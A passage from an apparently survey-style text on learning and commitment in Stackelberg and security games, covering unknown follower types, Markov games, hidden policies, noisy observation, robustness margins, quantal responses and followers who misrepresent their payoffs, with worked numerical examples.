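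Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, study a leader who knows neither the payoffs of the follower's possible types nor their probabilities. The follower's type is drawn at random in each round, and the result depends on what the leader sees afterwards.

If the leader sees only the follower's action, no algorithm can guarantee a reasonable regret. Consider a variant of the game from the fifth section in which the attacker stays away only if the defender's probability p is between 0.54 and 0.56. Suppose one type attacks in the north when p is too high and in the south when it is too low, while an equally common second type does the reverse. For any p outside the range, the defender sees attacks in the north and south equally often, so it can't tell whether to raise or lower p. It can only keep guessing values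 of p, and it needs more guesses when the range is narrower.

Bollini and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the follower's payoffs. For 32-bit numbers, the regret is on the order of 2⁶⁴.

If the leader also learns the type after each round, it can search for each type's switching points separately. The algorithm works in stages, each with an error tolerance ε:

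1. Play an allowed commitment repeatedly, for a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², to estimate how common each type is. Ignore types that are too rare to matter at this tolerance.
2. For each remaining type whose regions are still unknown, map them by trying commitments. Each trial has to continue until that type appears.
3. Discard every commitment that is clearly worse than the best one found so far, then halve ε and start the next stage.

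The later stages are longer but use only nearly optimal commitments, so regret grows roughly as √T when the number of leader actions is fixed. Earlier work showed that no algorithm can do better than √T in general, even if the leader knows every type's payoffs.

The guarantee holds only if some best commitment lies in a set of mixtures with positive volume that all produce the same replies. This excludes games like the earlier one, where the attacker stays away only at exactly 1/3, a value this kind of search is unlikely to hit. A real defender would also have to reliably identify who was behind each attack.

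Two other papers give the leader more information. In *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games (2025)*, the leader knows each type's payoffs but not how common the types are. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games (2025)*, the leader sees some context before each round that helps predict the type, as a network defender might use the origin of the traffic. The second paper gives the best achievable regret for such games, but its fast algorithms do not yet reach it.

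These guarantees apply to one-shot games played repeatedly against followers who best respond in every round. An attacker who expects to return may instead choose actions that misrepresent its preferences. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) shows that a follower who knows the leader's payoffs can gain by doing so. According to *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025), most earlier work avoids this problem by assuming that the follower is myopic or less patient than the leader. The paper finds that an uninformed leader can learn effectively against a fully informed, strategic follower in most games, but not all.

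### Learning in Markov games

Learning is harder in a Markov game because a far-sighted follower's reply in one state depends on the leader's policy in every state. Experimenting also conflicts with commitment, because the follower responds to what it expects the leader to do for the rest of the game, and a leader who plans to try other policies has not committed to the current one.

Most guarantees therefore assume myopic followers. For one leader and several such followers, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2023) give algorithms that learn from a limited amount of data. *Actions Speak What You Want (2023)* studies followers who are more likely to choose better actions but do not always choose the best one, and shows how to infer their preferences from their actions. Its main results are for myopic followers, with an extension to far-sighted ones.

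He, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games*, address far-sighted followers. Their algorithm alternates between learning the follower's best response to the leader's policy and learning the leader's best response to the follower's. The leader doesn't need to know the follower's payoffs. They prove that there is a unique equilibrium if each player has only one best response to any policy, and if small changes in one player's policy cause small enough changes in the other's best response. To meet these conditions, they smooth the players' choices so that each picks better actions with higher probability instead of always picking the best.

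In the leader's step, however, the follower's policy stays fixed, so the leader ignores how its policy affects the follower. The result is a Nash equilibrium, which may not be the leader's best commitment. In the original two-by-two game, without smoothing, the two steps end at U and L, the outcome of simultaneous play.

*Stackelberg Learning with Outcome-based Payment* studies general-sum Markov games in which the leader can also pay the follower for particular outcomes. It shows that planning in these games is computationally intractable even when the leader already knows the game, so a lack of data is not the only obstacle.

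Work from 2025 and 2026 has not removed these limits. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games (2025)*, which considers a leader with a very large population of followers, still describes a lack of practical algorithms with theoretical support. *CoNav-UAV (2026)*, a paper on coordinating drones, lists the requirements of existing methods for Markov games. Some need a follower whose objective changes smoothly with the leader's policy, or a game with a simple linear structure. Others need to know the follower's objective and the transition probabilities, or to be able to query the follower's best response to any policy. A defender facing real intruders can seldom meet any of these requirements.

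## When the policy or the state is hidden

Most of the models so far assume that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities in every state, which Sengupta and Kambhampati describe as a strong threat model. An attacker in a Markov game may have to watch for years to learn these probabilities, and some parts of a policy are never visible.

### Learning a policy by watching

Suppose an attacker wants to estimate one probability, such as the chance that the patrol boat leaves its base for A. To get within 0.05 of the true probability p with 95% confidence, the attacker needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05² observations. That is about 384 observations if p is 0.5 and 138 if p is 0.1.

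In a one-shot game that the defender plays afresh every day, 384 days of watching are enough, and an attacker who can see all the targets learns about them all at once. In a Markov game, only periods spent in the relevant state count. If the game is in that state 1% of the time, 384 observations take about 38,400 periods, or more than four years if a period lasts an hour. A history-dependent policy is even harder to learn, because each relevant history has its own probabilities. In some states, outsiders can't observe the policy at all. For example, nobody can see how a defender treats an intruder on the web server until an intruder gets there.

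The attacker needs less information than these figures suggest, since it only has to know enough to choose well. At the defender's optimum in the smaller boat game, attacking now and waiting are both worth 0.79, so an attacker who confuses the two loses nothing, and neither does the defender, because the game is zero-sum. In a general-sum game, a mistake that barely lowers the attacker's payoff can greatly lower the defender's.

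In the two-by-two game from the first section, suppose the follower counts how often the leader has played U, treats that share as the probability of U, and breaks ties in the leader's favour. The table gives the leader's expected payoff.

| Leader's probability of U | Follower has seen 10 rounds | Follower has seen 100 rounds | Follower knows the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | 1.75 | 1.59 | 2.50 |
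| 0.4 | 2.07 | 2.37 | 2.40 |
| 0.3 | 2.21 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Playing U with probability 0.499 is nearly optimal against a fully informed follower. Against one who has seen 100 rounds, it is worse than committing to D, because the follower has a nearly even chance of seeing U in more than half of them. It does slightly better after ten rounds, but only because exact ties are more common. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, by Karabag and colleagues, calls the leader's loss from this kind of learning the inferability gap. For several kinds of game, it bounds the gap by a function of the number of interactions and the randomness of the leader's strategy, so a less random strategy can be the better choice. The paper concerns cooperative settings, where the leader wants the follower to understand it, but a defender who relies on deterrence wants this too.

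*Security games with limited surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues) replaces the attacker who learns the exact strategy with one whose surveillance is limited. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues) adds a cost to surveillance, so the attacker also has to decide when to stop watching and attack. Both models concern one-shot security games, where limited surveillance matters most for ties. In the four-target example of the first section, the defender expects −0.5 because an attacker who is indifferent among all the targets picks the one best for the defender. An attacker who has watched for a few weeks would instead pick whichever target happened to look least protected. If each target were equally likely, the defender would expect about −2.1. To steer such an attacker, the defender has to shift enough coverage to outweigh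 the attacker's sampling error, and that shift may be far larger than the tiny one that breaks a tie in theory.

### Threats that nobody has seen

Observation cannot reveal a threat that works, because the defender never carries it out. In the server game from the fourth section, the defender threatens to shut the server down for good after the first theft. While the intruder lurks, the server runs in every period, as it would if the defender had no such plan.

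The intruder can find out whether the threat is real only by stealing. Suppose it believes with probability q that the threat is real. Stealing whenever it can gets the intruder 3 in total if the threat is real and 30 if it is not, so it expects 30 − 27q. Lurking gets it 10. The threat therefore deters the intruder only if 30 − 27q is at most 10, which means that q is at least 20/27, or about 0.74.

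A harsher punishment can deter an attacker who thinks it is less likely to be carried out. In Conitzer's counterexample, a believed probability of 1 in 900 is enough. The defender can also reveal the threat before any theft occurs, for example by publishing it or building it into software that outsiders can inspect. False alarms reveal it too, but each one makes the defender carry out the punishment when there was no theft.

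The problem is milder for stationary policies. In the tolerate-or-expel game, the defender's best policy uses a one-in-three risk of expulsion to make the attacker leave the entry state immediately. Each attacker who responds as intended spends only one period there, so a new attacker can learn the risk only from earlier ones. Estimating the risk to within 0.05 takes about 340 earlier attackers.

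### Does a little noise destroy the advantage?

Models of commitment assume that the leader moves first and the follower sees the move perfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) separated these two assumptions and found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage.

In the two-by-two game, the leader picks a row and cannot change it. The follower then sees a signal that matches that row 99% of the time. With a perfect signal, the leader would pick D and get 2.

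1. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which the leader picks D for certain. The follower expects D and plays R.
2. If the signal says U, the follower concludes that the signal is wrong, because the leader never picks U. It still plays R.
3. The leader can therefore pick U without consequences and get 3, so picking D for certain is not an equilibrium.

The only equilibrium without randomness is U and L, which gives the leader a payoff of 1. The same argument holds even if the noise is one in a million.

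Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out equilibria in which the players randomize. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the two-by-two game, the leader picks D with probability 0.99 and U with probability 0.01. A signal of U is then equally likely to be right or wrong, so the follower is indifferent and can answer it with L 51% of the time, which makes the leader indifferent between the rows. The leader gets 1.99, almost the full 2.

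The game has another mixed equilibrium, worth only 1.01 to the leader, so this reply works only if there is some reason to expect the better one. Van Damme and Hurkens show that one theory of how players choose among equilibria selects it. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) prove a related result for any number of players. Except for special payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise survives approximately when the noise is small. Experimental evidence also favours the leader. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of different quality, which found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

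A similar dispute arises when the follower must pay to observe the leader's action, rather than seeing it with noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* proves that, in many standard games, even a small observation cost gives the same equilibrium payoffs as if the action were invisible. A follower who expects a particular action has no reason to pay to confirm it, so the leader can switch to another. The value of commitment returns if the follower makes occasional mistakes. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the second player in a contest choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

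Bagwell's argument assumes a follower so certain of the leader's choice that no evidence could change its mind. An attacker that certain of a 50/50 patrol would attribute a year of nothing but U to chance. Real attackers watch because they are unsure, so noise alone is a weak reason to give up on commitment. A threat that the defender never carries out is a more serious problem, because it gives the attacker nothing to observe.

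### When watching makes no difference

A defender may not know whether the attacker is watching, or may face an attacker who sees only part of the defence, a case that *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) models. In some games this does not matter, because the best defence to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium defence. Korzhyk and colleagues prove this for one-shot security games in which the attacker attacks only one target and the defender may cover any subset of a permitted schedule.

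The proof compares each defence with those that hold the attacker's best expected payoff to the lowest possible level, E*.

1. The defender's Nash strategies are exactly the ones that achieve E*. This is familiar from zero-sum games. It extends to security games because covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so rescaling the attack probabilities turns the game into a zero-sum one with the same Nash defences.
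2. Suppose the best commitment left the attacker with more than E*. Take a defence that achieves E*, and reduce its coverage of the targets that the attacker liked best under the supposed best commitment, until each is worth slightly more than E*. The attacker still prefers these targets, but they have more coverage than before, so the defender does better. The supposed best commitment was therefore not the best.

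The second step requires the defender to uncover some targets without affecting others, which is why subsets of schedules have to be allowed.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example that violates this condition. One guard covers either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together, and the attacker is interested only in the first pair. The defender much prefers an attack on target 1, where its payoff is 9, or 10 if covered, to one on target 2, where its payoff is −3, or −2 if covered. Covering the first pair half the time keeps the attacker on target 1, but covering it more often would make the attacker switch to target 2. Without commitment, the guard always covers the first pair, and the attacker chooses target 2. The table gives the defender's payoffs, assuming that an attacker who is not watching expects the Nash defence.

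| How often the guard covers targets 1 and 2 | Attacker watches | Attacker does not watch |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 9.5 | −2.5 |
| Always | −2 | −2 |

Covering the pair half the time is better if the chance that the attacker is watching exceeds about 4%. Korzhyk and colleagues model a defender who knows only the probability that the attacker observes the strategy. They show that if the best commitment is also a Nash defence, it remains an equilibrium choice whatever that probability is.

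In 1,000 random games with ten targets for each setting, the best commitment against a single attack failed to be a Nash defence less than 6% of the time, even when the defender could not use subsets of schedules. With two or three simultaneous attacks, failures were common. A committed defender may protect a very sensitive target to steer the attacks elsewhere. Without commitment, protecting that target cannot influence the attacker, and guarding another target that the attacker will also hit may reduce the damage more.

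The one-shot result does not hold state by state in Markov games. Suppose a defender has two decoy machines and one sensor. An intruder gets 1 for attacking the decoy without the sensor and 0 for attacking the one with it. The defender learns something from either attack, and gets 2 if the attacked decoy has the sensor and 1 if it does not. In a single encounter, placing the sensor on each decoy half the time is both the defender's best commitment and its only Nash equilibrium strategy, and it gives the intruder an expected payoff of 0.5.

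Now suppose the intruder first chooses whether to enter the network or go elsewhere for a payoff of 0.54, in which case the defender gets nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the intruder enters only if the decoys are worth at least 0.6 to it. The defender does best to commit to leaving one of them unmonitored 60% of the time. This is not a Nash strategy for defending the decoys, because once the intruder attacks that machine, the defender would rather have the sensor there. An intruder who does not know the policy would expect the sensor to be split 50/50 and stay away.

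Commitment and simultaneous play coincide in zero-sum Markov games with equal discount factors, so the leader loses nothing by being observed. Sengupta and colleagues' lemma from the previous section covers some general-sum games, but only one state at a time. No condition like Korzhyk and colleagues' seems to be known for an entire general-sum Markov game.

### Sensors that the intruder may or may not see

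In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass compare intruders who know different amounts about the defence. The model represents a network as an attack graph, which shows which weaknesses lead to which others. The intruder is already somewhere in the network, but the defender does not know where and treats every position except the targets as equally likely. The defender places a fixed number of sensors, and an intruder who reaches one fails. The intruder makes a random number of moves before the defender returns. At the rates in the experiments, the intruder completes a two-step route 44% of the time and a five-step route 13%.

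The game is zero-sum, and the intruder plans its route with one of three kinds of information:

- It knows exactly where the sensors are.
- It knows nothing and treats every placement as equally likely.
- It holds uncertain beliefs that the defender has shaped, for instance by leaking misleading traces. The defender knows how these beliefs are distributed, but not which one the intruder holds.

In a small example, a defender has one sensor and an intruder has three routes to the target. The routes through B and through C each succeed 80% of the time if unguarded, and a longer one through D and E succeeds 35% of the time. An intruder who sees the sensor avoids it and succeeds 80% of the time, wherever the defender puts it. An intruder who considers every placement equally likely is indifferent between B and C. If that intruder always takes B and the defender knows this, a sensor at B stops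 the intruder every time.

The paper puts the attacker's success at 0.60 in this case, a 25% improvement on 0.80, but that figure is an average over all four placements, including three bad ones. The example also mistakenly has the intruder take route B when it believes B is slightly more likely to have the sensor. It should take C, but the two routes are interchangeable, so swapping the labels fixes the argument.

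Kouam and Rass rule out random placements as hard to carry out in practice, so an intruder who "sees the defence" in their model sees the actual placement, not just the probabilities. If the defender puts the sensor at B or C with equal probability, an intruder who knows only the odds succeeds 40% of the time on either short route and 35% on the long one.

| What the intruder knows | Where the defender puts the sensor | Intruder succeeds |
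|---|---|---|
| The exact placement | Anywhere | 80% |
| The probabilities only | B or C, half the time each | 40% |
| Nothing, and it always takes B | B | 0% |

Half of the intruder's success in the top row thus comes from seeing the draw, not from knowing the policy.

The study also uses attack graphs of real systems. In the graph of the MiR100, a mobile warehouse robot, the intruder usually has only one sensible route from each starting point, and many of these routes share one node. The best sensor placements and the results were the same whatever the intruder knew. With five sensors, the intruder succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the defender guarded the shortest paths.

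The graph of Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application, has 33 nodes and four largely separate lines of attack, so no single sensor blocks them all. Optimized placements reduced the intruder's success rate from about 37.5% with one sensor to 9% with five, while guarding shortest paths with five sensors left it at 27.5%. Here the best placement did depend on the intruder's information, and a defender who planned for a fully informed intruder did worse than necessary against one with uncertain beliefs.

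The placement that caps the success of the best-informed intruder is still a safe choice, because an intruder who knows less cannot do better against it. Counting on secrecy is riskier because the uninformed intruder in the model does not consider where a sensible defender would put sensors. An intruder who expected them at the obvious bottlenecks would avoid those if it could. The model also assumes that sensors never miss.

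### A defender who cannot see the intruder

In the intrusion study, the defender learns nothing about the intruder's position. More often, a defender gets imperfect signals, such as alarms, while the intruder knows exactly which machines it controls. Game theorists call this a one-sided partially observable game. The defender keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every signal.

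Suppose the defender thinks there is a 20% chance that an intruder is in the network. An alarm goes off in 80% of periods in which an intruder steals data and in 10% of all other periods. After an alarm, the defender's belief depends on what it expects an intruder to do:

- If an intruder would certainly steal, the belief rises to 67%.
- If it would steal half the time, the belief rises to 53%.
- If it would only lurk, the belief stays at 20%.

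The defender needs the attacker's policy to interpret its own signals, and the attacker's policy depends on how the defender will react to them. In a zero-sum game, value iteration over beliefs instead of states can compute both policies together. The attacker knows the true state and responds to it, so for any fixed defender policy, the defender's expected payoff is an average over states, weighted by the belief. Each policy's payoff is a straight line, and the defender's best payoff at each belief is the highest of these lines. If the defender loses 10 by ignoring the alarm when an attacker is present and nothing otherwise, and always loses 2 by shutting down, the lines cross where the probability of an attacker is 20%, and above that the defender should shut down. Although there are infinitely many beliefs, an algorithm can approximate the whole function by storing a finite number of lines.

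The 2021 paper on one-sided zero-sum games mentioned in the second section belongs to this family. Such methods assume that the defender knows the alarm rates and transition probabilities, and that the attacker's interests are exactly opposed to the defender's. They are also hard to apply to large networks, since a belief needs a probability for every network state. In a general-sum game, a committed defender must keep track of the threats and promises it has made as well as its belief.

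*Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2020) models intrusion as a general-sum game in which the defender does not commit to a strategy. The defender tracks suspicious flows of data through a computer system. Both players see where the flows are, but only the attacker knows which one is malicious. At each step the defender chooses which flow to inspect, if any. Inspections use resources and can give the wrong result. Neither player knows the other's strategy, so the solution is a Nash equilibrium.

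A solution to a minimum cut problem provably yields such an equilibrium. A minimum cut is the set of connections that takes the fewest resources to block while separating the entry points from the targets. For example, suppose every route runs through one backup program, which takes 5 units of resources to inspect, and one of two file servers, which take 2 units each. The minimum cut is then the pair of file servers, which takes 4 units in total. Standard algorithms find such cuts quickly. An earlier version of the game with discounted payoffs led to a nonlinear program whose solver might not converge, and using average payoffs avoids this problem. Tests of the method used records of a real data theft. The model assumes that the defender knows that exactly one flow is malicious and how often inspections go wrong. Because the defender does not commit, it cannot deter the attacker with threats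 it would rather not carry out.

### Private types on both sides

Sometimes the defender and attacker each hide something from the other, such as the defender's available staff and the attacker's equipment. *Stochastic Stackelberg games* (Vasal, 2020) models this by giving each player a private type that changes over time, with probabilities that depend on the players' actions. Each player sees all past actions but only its own type. The defender commits to a strategy and the attacker responds.

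A direct search over policies is hopeless because policies may depend on the whole history. With two actions and two types per player, each player can face 8,192 different histories by the fifth period, and a policy needs action probabilities for every one of them. Vasal's method replaces the history with a common belief, the probabilities that an outsider who saw only the actions would assign to each player's current type:

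1. Start with the last period. For every possible common belief, find the leader's best rule for turning its type into an action, given that the follower responds with its own best rule.
2. Record what each type of each player expects to get from this solution.
3. Move back one period and repeat, adding the recorded value of the belief that the players' actions will lead to.
4. Once the first period is done, play forward from the initial probabilities, updating the common belief after each pair of actions.

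The computation grows linearly with the number of periods, whereas the number of policies grows doubly exponentially. But the computation still grows steeply with the number of types. With two types per player and probabilities in steps of 1%, there are about 10,000 common beliefs to consider in each period, and with three types there are more than 26 million. Each belief requires solving an equation that may have no solution.

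Like the state-by-state methods in the sixth section, this method also finds the policies of a leader who can commit for only one period at a time. Vasal presents a theorem that these policies form a Stackelberg equilibrium in which no other commitment would be better for the leader at any point in the game. The theorem fails in the enter-or-leave game, which fits the model when the follower's type records whether it entered. Because the method solves the last period first, it gives the leader 0 in that game instead of 2.16.

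The common belief about types works because both players see every action. The method therefore suits a patrol that can watch what smugglers do without knowing how well equipped they are, but not a network where the defender cannot see the intruder's actions.

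## When the attacker does not respond as predicted

An attacker who knows the defender's policy may still respond in a way the defender did not plan for. The defender may be wrong about the attacker's payoffs or patience, or the attacker may choose carelessly or deliberately imitate a different kind of attacker.

### Why small errors cost so much

An optimal commitment usually leaves the follower indifferent between two actions. The leader shifts its probabilities to raise its own payoff, and often stops only because shifting them further would make the follower switch actions and sharply lower the leader's payoff.

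In the two-by-two game of the first section, the 50/50 commitment gives the leader 2.5 if the follower breaks the tie with R and 0.5 if it plays L. Suppose the follower's payoff from U and L is really 1.2 rather than 1. Against 50/50, the follower now expects 0.6 from L and 0.5 from R, so it plays L and the leader gets 0.5. A leader who knew the true payoff would move about 0.045 of its probability from U to D and get about 2.455, only about 0.045 less than the 2.5 it would get if the original payoff were correct.

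An error in the other direction does little harm. If the payoff is actually 0.8, the follower keeps playing R until the probability of U reaches about 0.556. A leader who keeps that probability at 0.5 gets 2.5 instead of 2.556.

The same thing happens in Markov games. In the tolerate-or-expel game with both discount factors at 1/2, the defender expels the attacker from the entry state with probability 1/3, which makes staying worth nothing to the attacker, and expects a total payoff of 2. If the attacker actually gets 1.2 from each period of toleration, staying is worth about 0.13 per period, so it stays until the defender expels it, and the defender's total payoff falls to 0.5. Expelling with probability 0.375 would have made the attacker leave at once, for a total payoff of 1.875.

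### Errors about patience

In a Markov game the defender can also misjudge the attacker's patience. In Jean-Marie's game from the third section, an attacker who leaves the state where the defender tolerates its presence gains x = 1 now but loses y = 2 in the next period, when the defender expels it from the other state. The attacker's net gain from leaving is 1 − 2γ₂, where γ₂ is its discount factor, so the threat of expulsion works only if γ₂ is above 0.5. Kudo and Akimoto give the general condition γ₂ · y > x.

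Suppose the defender plans for an attacker with discount factor γ₂ = 0.9, but the attacker's is actually 0.4. Leaving is now worth 0.2, so the attacker leaves every time. The defender, whose own discount factor is 0.9, expected 10 from the favoured state and gets 0. No other stationary policy does better against this attacker.

The condition also shows how errors in estimating the attacker's patience and payoffs add up. With γ₂ = 0.6, the threat works only if the attacker gains less than 1.2 by leaving, so a defender who slightly overestimates both the attacker's patience and its fear of expulsion can lose everything.

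A defender with memory can make a harsher threat by committing to expel the attacker in every period after it first leaves, whatever the state. Leaving is then worth 1 − 2γ₂/(1 − γ₂) to the attacker, which is negative for every discount factor above 1/3 and is about −0.33 at 0.4. In this game the harsher threat does not lower the defender's payoff even if it fails, because the defender gets 0 whether it expels the attacker or watches it leave. The attacker still has to know about the threat, as the previous section explained.

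### Safety margins

The direct remedy is for the leader to stop short of the point where the follower is indifferent. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies a leader who thinks the follower may pick any action whose payoff to the follower is less than δ below the best available, and who plans for whichever of these actions hurts the leader most. The same margin can cover a wrong estimate of the follower's payoffs, a follower who misreads the policy, and a follower who is careless.

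In the two-by-two game, a margin of δ means playing U with probability (1 − δ)/2, which gives the leader 2.5 − δ/2. A margin of 0.2 lowers the leader's payoff by 0.1, but it would have protected the leader against the follower whose payoff was really 1.2.

In general, the leader's loss from requiring a margin δ depends on the inducibility gap Δ, the largest number such that, for every follower action, some leader strategy makes that action better for the follower than all the others by at least Δ. In the two-by-two game Δ is 1, since always playing D makes R better than L by 1 and always playing U makes L better than R by 1. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the leader loses at most δ/Δ as long as δ is smaller than Δ.

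The proof starts from the ordinary best commitment and replaces a share δ/Δ of it with the strategy that makes the desired reply better for the follower than any other by Δ. Under the mixture, that reply is better by at least δ, so the follower still chooses it, and the leader loses at most the payoff that the replaced share contributed.

Once δ reaches Δ, the protection can disappear abruptly. In the two-by-two game the leader still gets 2 at δ = 1, but for any larger δ the follower might answer D with L, and the leader can count on only 1. That is its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee whatever the follower does, so raising δ further does not lower it. The problem is much worse in the fifth section's game, where the attacker stays away only if p is between 0.54 and 0.56. No commitment there makes staying away better for the attacker by more than 0.01, so if the attacker may accept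 a larger loss than that, the defender can lose its whole payoff.

The two-by-two game in the first section has no weak Stackelberg equilibrium, so the leader has no best commitment when ties are broken against it. Gan, Han and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding actions exactly δ below the best from the attacker's possible responses, and prove that a best commitment then exists for any positive δ. If Δ is positive, the leader's payoff approaches that of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium as δ shrinks to zero, so the optimistic convention on ties is harmless as an approximation. It is not harmless when Δ is zero.

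The margin also makes the problem harder to solve. A few linear programs solve the ordinary problem, but finding a nearly optimal robust commitment is NP-hard. The exact algorithm checks every set of replies that the follower might consider, which is manageable for ten follower actions (1,024 sets) but not for thirty (more than a billion).

These results are for one-shot games. For stationary policies in a Markov game, the defender can build a simple version into the mathematical program of the fifth section by changing the left side of constraint 3 from 0 to δ · (1 − φ(b | s)). The predicted reply must then beat every alternative by at least δ in every state, so an attacker who picks one action in each state, and whose plan is always less than δ worse than the best, must follow the prediction. If there is a tie the defender cannot break, the program has no solution. In the small boat game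 of the second section, for example, no defender policy could make the attacker strictly prefer to wait.

A margin can also lower the defender's payoff more in a Markov game. In tolerate-or-expel, with both discount factors at 1/2, a margin of 0.1 raises the probability of expulsion from 0.33 to 0.46 and lowers the defender's total from 2 to about 1.63. In the two-by-two game, the same margin lowers the defender's payoff by 0.05. The risk of expulsion deters the attacker only through later periods, which count for half as much, so the defender has to raise that risk a lot to make the attacker slightly prefer the intended action.

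*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) extends worst-case planning to random processes in continuous time with several followers. It argues that a single indifferent follower might well choose the option the leader prefers, but that several followers choose among equilibria, and the one the leader prefers may be worse for all of them than another. The leader therefore plans for the equilibrium that is worst for it.

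### Attackers who choose imperfectly

Worst-case planning assumes that a careless attacker makes its mistakes on purpose. The main alternative is the quantal response model, in which a follower plays each action with probability proportional to e^(λ · expected payoff). At λ = 0 the follower chooses uniformly at random and, as *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) puts it, ignores the leader completely. As λ grows, its behavior approaches a best response.

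In the two-by-two game, the follower then plays R with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λ(1 − 2p))), where p is the probability that the leader plays U. The table gives the leader's best commitment for three values of λ.

| λ | Best probability of U | Leader's payoff | Leader's payoff from 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.54 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 2.27 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 2.47 | 1.5 |

The leader's payoff now changes smoothly with p instead of dropping suddenly. The 50/50 commitment does poorly throughout because an indifferent follower picks either action with equal probability. The best margin depends on how careful the follower is. At λ = 1, the follower is so careless that it isn't worth influencing, and the leader does best to play U, which has a higher payoff than D in every column.

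According to *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022), researchers use the quantal response model widely in security games, and some real deployments rely on it. The leader must estimate λ as well as the follower's payoffs, but the follower's imperfect choices reveal more about those payoffs than perfect ones would. Suppose λ = 10 and the leader commits to p = 0.4. The follower plays R 88% of the time if its payoff from U and L is 1, and 77% of the time if it is 1.2. A perfect optimizer would play R every time in both cases, so the leader could not tell the two payoffs apart by watching it.

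*Actions Speak What You Want* extends the model to Markov games. The follower maximizes its payoffs plus a bonus for randomness, which produces quantal responses in every state. Its response to any leader policy is unique, so ties never arise. The leader sees the states, both players' actions and its own payoffs, and estimates the follower's payoffs by finding those that make the observed actions most likely. The algorithms are sample-efficient in general, but the paper shows that they run fast only for the case of myopic followers in games with a simple linear structure, and leaves other cases open.

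The bonus for randomness makes a state more attractive to a far-sighted follower if it offers more options, even identical ones. With λ = 10, replacing one attack with ten equally good ones raises the state's value to the modelled attacker by ln(10)/10, or about 0.23. A defender who lists attacks in finer detail in one part of a network could therefore predict, without good reason, that attackers will head there.

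### Attackers who pretend

As discussed in Section 7, an attacker can misrepresent its preferences to a defender who is learning from its responses, typically by responding as a different type of attacker would.

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give an example with one guard and two targets. If the attacker hits an unguarded target, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 3 at target A or 1 at target B. If the target is guarded, both players get 0.

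A defender who knows this guards A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. Both targets are then worth 0.75 to the attacker, who breaks the tie by attacking A, and the defender's expected payoff is −0.25. If the attacker always responds as though A were worth only 1, the defender learns to guard each target with probability 1/2. Attacking A is then worth 1.5 to the attacker, and the defender's expected payoff falls to −0.5.

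The defender in this example ends up with its maximin strategy, which gives it the best guarantee against the worst possible attacker. Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that in one-shot security games the attacker always has an optimal lie that leads the defender to this strategy. The defender could have computed it without learning anything about the attacker, so the learning is wasted. If the maximin strategy gives every target some protection but none of them full protection, it is optimal for the attacker to pretend that its payoffs are the exact opposite of the defender's.

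*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in one-shot games in general, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. The follower plays its part in that outcome if the leader makes the intended commitment, and responds to any more tempting commitment in a way that hurts the leader. Some set of false payoffs always makes this behaviour look rational, and the follower can compute the best such payoffs for itself in polynomial time.

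In the two-by-two game, the follower can pretend that it gets 0.01 instead of 1 when the leader plays D and it plays R. It then seems to prefer R only when the leader plays U less than about 1% of the time. The leader therefore commits to playing U about 1% of the time and gets 2.01 instead of 2.5, while the follower gets 0.99 instead of 0.5.

A follower's lie can also help the leader. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. An honest follower always defects, so the leader defects too. If the follower pretends to be someone who would return cooperation, the leader cooperates and both do better.

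In their version, the follower claims that mutual cooperation is worth 1 to it. This works only if the leader must pick a single action. A leader who can randomize would cooperate half the time and get −0.5, and the follower would be back at −2. Claiming a value of 0 works in both cases, because the follower then seems willing to cooperate only if the leader is certain to cooperate.

*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) gives a more recent example of a lie that helps the leader. The leader repeatedly estimates a private number that affects both players' costs, and the follower has a limited budget for distorting what the leader observes. In one case, the distortion partly cancels a bias in the leader's estimates and so reduces the leader's regret. The paper also proves lower bounds on regret for a given budget and shows that a simple learning rule matches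 their order of growth if the follower is approximately rational.

### Making lies unprofitable

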